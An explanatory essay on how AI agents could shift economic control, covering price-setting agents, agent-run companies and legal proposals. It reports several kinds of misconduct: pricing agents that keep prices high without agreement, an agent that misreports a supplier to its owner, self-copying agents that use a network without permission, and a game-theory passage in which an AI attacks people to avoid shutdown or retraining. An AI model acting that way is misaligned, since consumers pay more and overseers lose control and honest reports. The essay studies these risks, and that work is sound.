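In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that speeds up the loss of control. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible, and cites *War and Technology* (2016), in which the historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door that people decide whether to walk through. People may also react before much has happened. Depositors who believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money,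 which makes it fail even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the workshop's purchasing manager might refuse to write down what he knows because he expects the agent to replace him, or a bank might stop lending to firms whose owners can't explain their own contracts.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and reply that companies would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that events would follow one smooth path, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. If the purchasing manager keeps his knowledge to himself, for example, the workshop may lose orders to a competitor whose manager shared his.

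### Would owning the firm be enough?

Alexander raised an obvious objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to earlier ones, so every company should ultimately serve some human demand. People must also have put up the original money, so human shareholders should be at the end of every chain of ownership, however many automated funds stand in between.

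Alexander thought this could fail only by accident. If one company used steel to make mining robots and another used mining robots to produce steel, they could keep trading indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted either product. Small errors could also add up along a chain of companies. If each of a hundred companies kept 99 per cent of what the one before it was trying to achieve, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive. Alexander did not know whether a whole economy could drift like this, and both cases depend on nobody noticing and stepping in.

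But even if people stay at the end of the chain, they may receive the income without controlling how it is earned. A share usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. She can collect dividends without understanding the business, but her vote helps only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one, has some alternative to the agents, and can make sure her decision is carried out. Suppose the workshop's owner tells her agent to stop buying from a foundry that pollutes a river. The agent reports that it has found a new supplier, but this supplier is a middleman that buys from the same foundry. The owner still earns $200,000 a year, but her decision has not reduced the pollution.

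Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss, in which people stay rich but can no longer direct resources towards what they care about. It would barely show up in standard economic statistics, because profits, output and household incomes could all be rising.

Ownership still gives her some power. She can sell the firm, close it or hire an auditor to trace the castings. Shareholders of a large company can replace its managers through a takeover or a contested vote, which Aghion and Tirole treat as an expensive way of taking back authority. Because these remedies are so expensive, they protect owners better against disasters than against a steady series of small decisions they would not have made. They also weaken if every available manager, auditor and buyer relies on similar agents.

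Other people may gain the control that the owner loses. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. They point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more harm it can do if it later acts against her interests.

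Users with more skill, money and data are likely to protect themselves better, because they can build or customise their own agents. A car manufacturer might do so, but a twenty-person workshop will probably rent a standard product. The workshop's owner could hold every share in the firm and still have no say when the provider changes how the agent ranks suppliers.

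## Could AI agents come to control prices and access to markets?

AI agents could shape a market without owning anything in it. Sellers' agents could keep prices high without agreeing to do so, and buyers' agents could decide which sellers get customers. If most agents run on the same few models, they could also make the same mistake, and prices would reflect it instead of what people want. The evidence is strongest for high prices, which researchers have found in simulations and at German petrol stations. Power would more often go to the company that runs the marketplace or supplies the agents, and seldom to the agents themselves.

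### How two sellers can keep prices high

Suppose the bicycle-parts firm and one rival sell similar brake levers. A lever costs $10 to make, and 1,000 people a week consider buying one. Each firm sees the other's price and can change its own every week. A standard formula for how buyers choose between similar products gives these weekly profits, to the nearest $10:

| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
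|---|---|---|---|
| $14.73 | $14.73 | $2,230 | $2,230 |
| $19.25 | $19.25 | $3,370 | $3,370 |
| $16.62 | $19.25 | $4,120 | $2,010 |

When both firms charge $14.73, neither can gain by changing its price on its own, so economists treat this as the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge $19.25.

If the firm and its rival both charge $19.25, the firm can earn an extra $750 in a week by cutting its price to $16.62. If the rival never reacted, the firm could do this every week, and the high price would not last. Suppose instead that the rival drops its price to $14.73 the next week, the firm matches it, and both then go back to $19.25. The week of low prices costs the firm $1,140, so the cut leaves it $390 worse off. The rival loses money that week too, which gives it a reason to return to the high price soon.

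Managers of competing firms who agree on prices are running a cartel, which competition law forbids. Pricing programs might reach the same result without communicating.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simple learning programs in a simulated market that used the same formula. Each program could charge one of 15 prices. It kept a score for every price in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. That made 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updated one score:

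new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the new situation)

The number *α* sets how fast each program learns, and *δ* sets the weight it gives future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to the price with the best score. They had no information about how demand worked and no instructions to cooperate.

They typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. In the brake-lever example, 85 per cent would mean about $3,200 a week for each firm. With three or four sellers, the programs still colluded substantially, though less. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Programs that gave little weight to future profit, or kept no record of past prices, gained much less. This suggested that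 the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

The programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or 97 years if prices changed every hour. They began raising prices much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and doubt that the programs learned to punish at all. They found the same high prices, and prices again fell and then recovered after the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Using the dollar amounts from the brake-lever example, the seller that cut its price gained about $350 at first and then lost about $2,080. But the programs usually reacted the same way when the researchers forced one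 of them to raise its price, which a competitor would have little reason to punish.

The researchers also calculated the best possible response to each program. It would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, so the right price cuts would have been profitable, but the programs had stopped experimenting before they found them. When the researchers matched programs from different pairs and switched off learning, 80 per cent of the price increase disappeared. The increase was also much smaller when programs could choose among 200 prices, as a real shop can, instead of 15.

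If this is right, the owners in such a market still control their prices. One of them could bring prices down by replacing her program, at least until the new pair of programs adapted to each other. But their customers would pay higher prices that nobody had decided to charge.

### Language models

Language models can set prices without a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy received recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

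The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One contained a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A business owner could easily write either prompt without thinking about competitors.

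Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier point and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more. They report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

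Prices also depend on how a firm sets up the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every sale and competition should push prices down to cost. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary and chose a set of probabilities every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one model held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its prompt could therefore miss why prices were high.

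Agents that bargain over each deal could also miss deals that would benefit both sides. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager to reach agreement than they are, and that an AI agent can be as stubborn as its owner likes. Suppose a casting costs the foundry $80 to make and is worth $100 to the bicycle-parts firm. If the firm's agent won't pay more than $85 and the foundry's won't accept less than $95, the sale fails and the two businesses lose the $20 gain they could have shared.

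### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as more changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, according to an earlier summary by two of them (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About 20 per cent of stations met this test.

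Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so comparing their margins directly could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, reasoning that head offices often help pay for new technology. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had just helped stations predict demand, those without competitors should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted the software, and there they rose by almost 40 per cent. These stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase.

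This is good evidence that software can weaken competition outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because the programs predate today's language models. The researchers also had to infer which stations used software, and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If neighbouring stations did, the product's supplier might have had more influence over local prices than any station owner.

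### Shared software and the law

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a company that adopted pricing software on its own would not break the competition laws of most countries, even if prices rose. The law is less clear when competitors get their software from the same supplier, because the supplier could collect data from all of them and coordinate their prices.

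American cases over pricing software have depended largely on what information competitors shared. Guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software, but in *Gibson v Cendyn* (2025) a federal appeals court held that the licences did not in themselves restrain competition. The Justice Department had a stronger complaint against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because it alleged that the company used private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old.

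A California law in force since January 2026 bans companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. Such rules would be much harder to apply to two separate programs that track public prices and share nothing, like those in the experiments.

Companies still have to understand their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

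### Which sellers get chosen

Buyers' agents could affect a market more directly, because a seller that no agent considers makes no sales at any price. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents asked for services such as restaurant meals and home repairs, and businesses' agents replied with offers. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system showed them the right businesses, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality.

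If real agents behaved like this, the bicycle-parts firm would do better to spend money on a faster sales agent than on better hubs. Whoever ran the marketplace could also favour a seller just by delivering its messages first.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, ratings, reviews and labels in a mock online shop to measure how each affected an AI agent's choice. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed in which column they preferred. They avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those that the platform endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings made products more likely to be chosen, but the size of these effects varied widely between models.

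Sellers can exploit these habits. In the same study, an AI agent working for a seller made small changes to a product description, and in some cases the product's market share rose substantially even though the product was no better. In some tests, one model made most of its purchases from a few products, and another model preferred different ones. A seller could therefore lose many customers when they switched to a new model, even if neither the product nor the customers' tastes had changed.

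Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models may choose more sensibly, but whoever arranges the list would still have an advantage. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases, and consumers lose even though nobody has made an agreement.

### Can a website shut agents out?

A platform can avoid competition from outside agents by blocking them. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes two kinds of shopping agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform, as rented shoes belong to a bowling alley. It is convenient but may never show a competitor's product. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and works across many sites. If large marketplaces admit only their own agents, a user's agent can't check whether she is getting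 a good deal.

Amazon has its own shopping agent and has been trying to keep other companies' agents off its site. Its dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops for users, became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site.

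The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*), because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). They left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

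Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Both moves rely on contract law. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. The appeals court's reasoning may have made this argument more attractive, because if the user is the one visiting the site, she is bound by its terms.

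Amazon has reasons besides avoiding competition. It compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

The August ruling stopped Amazon from using that injunction to keep Perplexity out, but not from blocking agents by technical means. A small shop that shut out popular agents would mostly hurt itself. Amazon can do so because customers who want its range of products will shop there by hand or use Amazon's own agent. In this dispute Amazon has more control than the agents, and the courts may decide how much it keeps.

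### When agents make the same mistake

Agents could also distort prices without anyone trying to profit from it. When agents misunderstand what their users want, some users get the wrong product. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, unless each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out (Hadfield and Koh).

Suppose 10,000 people each send an agent to buy a bicycle lamp. Half want a bright one and half want a lightweight one, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of buying the wrong kind. If the mistakes are independent, about 500 people in each group get the wrong lamp. These errors cancel out, so shops still sell 5,000 of each kind, give or take a few dozen, and manufacturers can tell from sales how many of each to make.

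Now suppose all the agents run on one model that is slightly biased towards bright lamps. It gets every order for a bright lamp right, but buys a bright one for 10 per cent of the people who wanted a light one. This means 500 people get the wrong lamp, half as many as before. But shops now sell 5,500 bright lamps and 4,500 light ones, so the price of bright lamps may rise and factories may switch to making them. A more accurate model can therefore distort a market more if everyone uses it.

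Such distortions can help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) in which an AI system deliberately biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. They also cite work by Dai and Koh (2024), in which the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the agents' mistakes.

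Automated trading in financial markets can quickly move a price away from what people think an asset is worth. On 6 May 2010, according to US regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its speed to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell by about 5 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

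In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined individual trades from that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. Programs that worked well on an ordinary day made the collapse worse, without malfunctioning, when one seller was unusually large. Both of Hadfield and Koh's conditions had failed, since the seller was big enough to move the price and many programs reacted in similar ways.

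Nobody controlled the fall, but the exchange could end it because all trade in these contracts passed through its system. Trade in steel or bicycle lamps is spread across thousands of sellers, so no single operator could pause it. But a factory takes longer than five minutes to change what it makes, so people would have more time to notice a mistake.

### The companies that supply the models

Most of these problems would be worse if a few companies supplied most of the agents. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, point out that training a large AI model has high fixed costs, while the cost of running agents depends mostly on how much they are used. They expect the market for agents to become about as concentrated as the market for models if successful agent providers have to build their own models. Providers that rent a model can still compete by using data that others don't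 have.

A supplier of AI agents could gain power over prices without sharing data among its customers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a supplier could engage in "backdoor collusion" by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high when they interact. Each seller would have reason to buy the agent because it would raise profits, and the supplier could charge for part of the gain. Investigators might find no communication between the sellers.

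Buyers have some protection because they can compare agents from several suppliers, and some companies publish models that anyone can download and modify. But in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices without noticing, so many users may not know when to switch. Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that either platform-owned or user-owned agents could dominate, and that the outcome would be hard to reverse once companies had set the defaults.

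This power would affect the bicycle-parts firm mainly through lost orders. If a purchasing manager at one bicycle maker dislikes the firm's brake levers, the firm loses one customer. Suppose instead that AI agents buy 2,000 of its levers a week, and that agents running on one company's model buy half of those. If an update made that model choose another brand, the firm could lose 1,000 sales a week, even if the company that released the update had never heard of the firm.

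## Could a business exist with no human in charge?

A business with no human in charge may already be legal in some American states, but there is no well-documented example of one. Software cannot own anything, but a company can, and its founder might write its rules so that software makes every decision and nobody can overrule it. The blockchain organisations that came closest to this still depended on people. Some legal scholars want to give AI systems a legal form because they think it would make the systems easier to control.

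### Software as property

Unlike human beings and companies, AI agents are not legal persons, so they can't own property, make contracts, sue or be sued in their own right. LoPucki (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Entities* that the law treats a program as property, however intelligent it is. The bicycle-parts firm can therefore own its purchasing agent, which can't itself own anything, including the firm's lathes.

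Software can still hold money in a practical sense. The law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that Bitcoin lets a program do business without the traditional financial system. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key. Suppose the purchasing agent held the only key to an account containing $50,000. Nobody else could spend the money. But if a supplier took the money and sent no springs, the agent could not sue. The firm would have to sue instead, because the law would treat the contract as the firm's.

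A business run by software needs a legal person to hold its assets. The simplest arrangement is an ordinary company whose owner lets agents decide everything, and who keeps formal authority but perhaps little real authority. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2016) warned that programmers might then be the only people with real influence over the company, and that company law hardly covers them.

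### A company without members

Removing the owner altogether is harder. In Delaware, the directors of a corporation must be human beings. A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible, because its owners (called members) can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses this freedom to put software in control. If the owner of the bicycle-parts firm wanted her agents to carry on after she retired, she would take four steps:

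1. She sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as her AI system decides.
3. She transfers the workshop, the machines and the AI system to the LLC.
4. She leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC would then own both the lathes and the software that decides how to use them. The software would have no rights of its own, but it could exercise the company's. If someone sued, the software would need to hire a lawyer, since a company that doesn't respond loses by default. The owner could arrange this before she left.

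The fourth step is the controversial one, and Bayern offers two ways to avoid it. The owner could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that neither has a human member. Alternatively, she could keep human members but make them powerless. For example, she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no, so that at most 980 could vote in favour. Bayern (2019) asks in a blog post whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

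### Would courts allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would not accept an LLC with no members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. LoPucki also questions whether LLCs can exist without members, but accepts that having two companies own each other would work.

Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time with no members. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Even dissolution only begins the winding up of the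 company, which can take years, and the software might manage it.

Scherer objects more broadly that courts would find the arrangement absurd, however the statutes are worded. Bayern asks who would bring a case. He imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company that owns it. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and it is unclear who should get the house if a judge dissolves the LLC. Judges can dissolve an LLC that cannot practicably carry on under its operating agreement, but they do so sparingly, and usually because a member has asked.

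The house example helps Bayern's case because the seller got a fair price. If the LLC had cheated a thousand pensioners, they would be entitled to sue, and a judge would have good reason to look for a human to hold responsible. But Bayern needs only one state to accept his method. Other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so an LLC formed there could do business elsewhere.

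### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki largely agrees that such companies are possible, and thinks they would be very dangerous. He calls them algorithmic entities: companies in which software makes all the decisions and humans can no longer modify it. He expects them to do best at crime, because police can't arrest software and courts can't meaningfully punish it. The company gives the software an identity, so it can hire staff, open bank accounts and trade with people who don't know that no human is in charge.

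Outsiders would struggle to detect a business with no human in charge. LoPucki cites a study in which J.C. Sharman's team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. LoPucki himself filed an annual report for a Delaware corporation that had no directors. The state accepted his payment and in August 2017 still listed the company as in good standing.

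He proposes that governments regulate how developers program advanced AI, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company name the people who ultimately own it, and trace international payments in real time. He doubts that governments will make these changes, because they compete to register companies. Registering companies brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, and founders who dislike one state's rules can register in another.

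Events since then have partly supported LoPucki's view. Congress passed an ownership disclosure law in 2021, which he had thought unlikely. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the owner of a Delaware LLC again has no federal duty to report who she is.

Gervais and Nay, who work on law and AI, are more optimistic. They argue that businesses commonly require one another to carry liability insurance, so an AI system told to keep an LLC insured would have a reason to learn the law and obey it. This argument works for a company that wants respectable customers, but not for the criminal companies that worry LoPucki.

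LoPucki may also have underestimated how hard it is to make a profit. He wrote in 2018 that most commentators thought software as sophisticated as the programs that had beaten the best chess and Go players could run a profitable business. Much more advanced agents have since made a profit from vending machines, Bayern's original example, but have lost money on more ambitious businesses. An ownerless company that kept losing money would run out of cash, and nobody would be obliged to supply more.

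### What blockchain organisations have shown

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money in smart contracts, and people who hold its tokens vote on how to use it. The best known, The DAO, raised about $150 million in the cryptocurrency ether in spring 2016. It was supposed to work like an investment fund without managers, but people still had a large part in it. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund, and curators chosen by the founders decided which proposals could go to a vote.

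The DAO never funded a project. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw that allowed repeated withdrawals of the same money, and took ether worth about $50 million. The code ran as written, and no manager had the power to stop the withdrawals. After a month of argument, most of the people who ran the Ethereum blockchain's computers agreed to alter its records so that investors could get their money back. The people who maintained the underlying system could therefore overrule the organisation, even though it had no boss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that the tokens were securities, partly because investors had relied on the work of the founders and curators.

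Later court cases dealt with who is liable when a DAO breaks the law or loses money. In *CFTC v Ooki DAO* (2023), the founders of a trading platform had handed control to token holders, hoping to put it out of regulators' reach. A federal court in California let the regulator deliver its lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. The DAO never responded. The court treated it as an unincorporated association, fined it $643,542 and ordered it to close its website.

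Token holders can also be at personal risk. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), customers sued after losing money in a theft, and in *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), an investor sued after losing money on tokens. In both cases, federal judges in California accepted that the DAO might be a general partnership, in which every partner can be liable for all the debts. The defendants in *Samuels* included large venture capital firms. Both were early rulings that only allowed the claims to proceed, but they suggest that someone who launched an AI-run business without registering a company could be personally liable for all its debts.

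Registration reduces this risk. Wyoming and Tennessee allow DAOs to register under statutes that recognise governance "exercised through a consensus algorithm", as *How to Count AIs* notes. Wyoming requires the underlying smart contracts to be updatable, so someone must be able to update them. According to the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*, such laws, including one that the Marshall Islands adopted in 2022, don't address organisations with no human members.

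The software in these organisations could take deposits, count votes and send payments without staff. But people wrote the software, cast the votes and dealt with the consequences when it failed. A DAO in which AI agents held most of the tokens would be a much better test of whether a business can run without people.

### The A-corp

LoPucki worries that software will hide inside companies, but in *How to Count AIs* (March 2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose putting it there deliberately. They imagine a woman who lets an AI agent speed up her home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others say they followed instructions, and nobody can say how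 many were involved. The seventeen copies might count as one agent because they are identical, or as seventeen because each has its own task and memory.

The paper divides this counting problem in two. "Thin" identity means knowing which human is behind an AI system's action. "Thick" identity means knowing which collection of AI processes shares a lasting set of goals, so that a penalty would change its behaviour. The paper argues that thin identity is not enough, because an owner often cannot foresee what her agents will do, and watching everything they do would defeat the purpose of having them. It compares relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee.

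The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would be a legal person, like an ordinary company. A public registry would list its owners and the digital keys that prove an agent acts for it. The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's act.

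This would help with disputes like the one over the workshop's aluminium. The supplier could check the registry before accepting an order for ten tonnes a month. If the agent were permitted to order only two, the order would fail at once, and nobody would have to argue later about what the supplier should have known.

*How to Count AIs* predicts that thick identity will develop through self-interest. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goal is. If it gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the money on something else or break the law and incur a fine. Careless A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave roughly like single agents with consistent goals. Courts could then influence them through fines without having to decide whether a group of AI copies is one agent.

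The argument is weaker for agents with short-term goals. An agent whose only goal is to deliver 2,000 springs by Friday has little reason to avoid a fine next year. The manager above it might have a reason, but only if its goals extend that far into the future.

*How to Count AIs* also accepts that A-corps would not work if they were optional. Fraudsters would avoid registering, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle would have had no chance to check beforehand who was behind it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a similar difficulty in "open environments", where agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. *How to Count AIs* proposes eventually requiring agents to act through A-corps for anything economically significant, and requiring businesses to check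 their credentials. LoPucki would predict that A-corps would move to lenient countries. To prevent this, governments could make registration a condition of access to American markets and computing power.

An A-corp still has a human at the top, who could pay herself all its money and close it. If the A-corp performed well, she might let the AI systems spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar choice for lawmakers. They could make a registered human legally responsible for everything an agent does, although few laws hold people responsible for what they could not foresee or prevent. Or they could give agents legal personality, which would require the agents to have assets that a court could seize.

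### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein had already gone further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that advanced AI systems should themselves have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They propose these rights to keep humans safe, whether or not AI systems can suffer.

Their argument concerns AI systems that are as capable as people and have goals people don't share. People would want to switch such a system off or retrain it. The system would expect this, and would have reason to disable people first. Simple illustrative numbers show the problem, with the human payoff first in each pair:

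| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack AI | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the two firms faced when they swapped test results, so both sides attack and each get 1 instead of 3. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change it.

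Rights to contract and own property could change it, because they would let the two sides trade. An AI system has no reason to work for payment if anyone can take the payment away. Suppose each side expects to gain another 5 from years of trade, which would end if either attacked:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| People attack AI | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

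A side that attacks a peaceful partner now gets 4 instead of 8, so peace can last. Peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour many small deals over one grand bargain. Each deal puts little at risk and gives both sides something to lose by fighting.

With these numbers, peace requires trade to be worth more than 1 to each side. That condition could be harder to meet if AI systems became better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can draw 100 designs or check 50 deliveries, and a person can draw one design or check five deliveries. In the time it takes to check one delivery, the agent could draw two designs, while the person could draw only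 a fifth of a design. Both gain if the agent gives the person one design for each delivery the person checks.

The principle shows that trade yields some gain, but not that the gain is large. An AI system might earn a little by trading with people and much more by taking the land and electricity they use. The payoff from a successful attack in the table would then rise above 8, and peace would break down even though trade was still profitable.

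### Would AI-held wealth compound?

Both proposals face the objection that AI systems could grow rich enough to displace people. AI-run companies that started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvested all their returns of 15 per cent a year would hold half of it after about 51 years, if other wealth grew by 5 per cent a year. With A-corps, human shareholders would still own the companies' wealth, even if they no longer decided how to use it. If AI systems could own property directly, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes, people might have no claim to the wealth.

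*How to Count AIs* answers that governments could tax the wealth and share it out. Heavy taxes can lead people to work less, but AI systems may not value leisure, so taxing them might do less harm. In the example, a 60 per cent tax on the companies' returns would cut their growth to 6 per cent a year, and they would need about 485 years to reach half. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, limit an A-corp's size until it had earned trust, or require developers to train AI systems in different ways so that they did not all share the same goals.

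A related objection is that an AI system might behave well until it was rich enough to turn on people. *How to Count AIs* replies that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. Other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would also have a reason to help stop a dangerous one.

These replies depend on people keeping their political power while they lose economic power. Kulveit and colleagues, in their account of gradual disempowerment, and LoPucki both give reasons to doubt that they would. LoPucki points out that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, and that companies run by algorithms would probably have the same right. Rich A-corps could use it to campaign against the 60 per cent tax. The tax would be easiest to introduce while A-corps were still small, and it would have to survive every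 later election.

### Laws against AI personality

Some legislatures have already rejected legal personality for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI.

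These laws would stop a court from treating an AI agent as a person. They do much less to block Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the LLC, not the software. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers. It will lapse unless it passes by the end of December 2026, when the state's two-year legislative session ends.

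Even a ban like Ohio's would be hard to enforce against a founder who named a human manager and paid him to approve whatever the software proposed. The company's paperwork would be in order, so an inspector would have to find out whether the manager had ever rejected a proposal.

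## Which rules could keep people in control?

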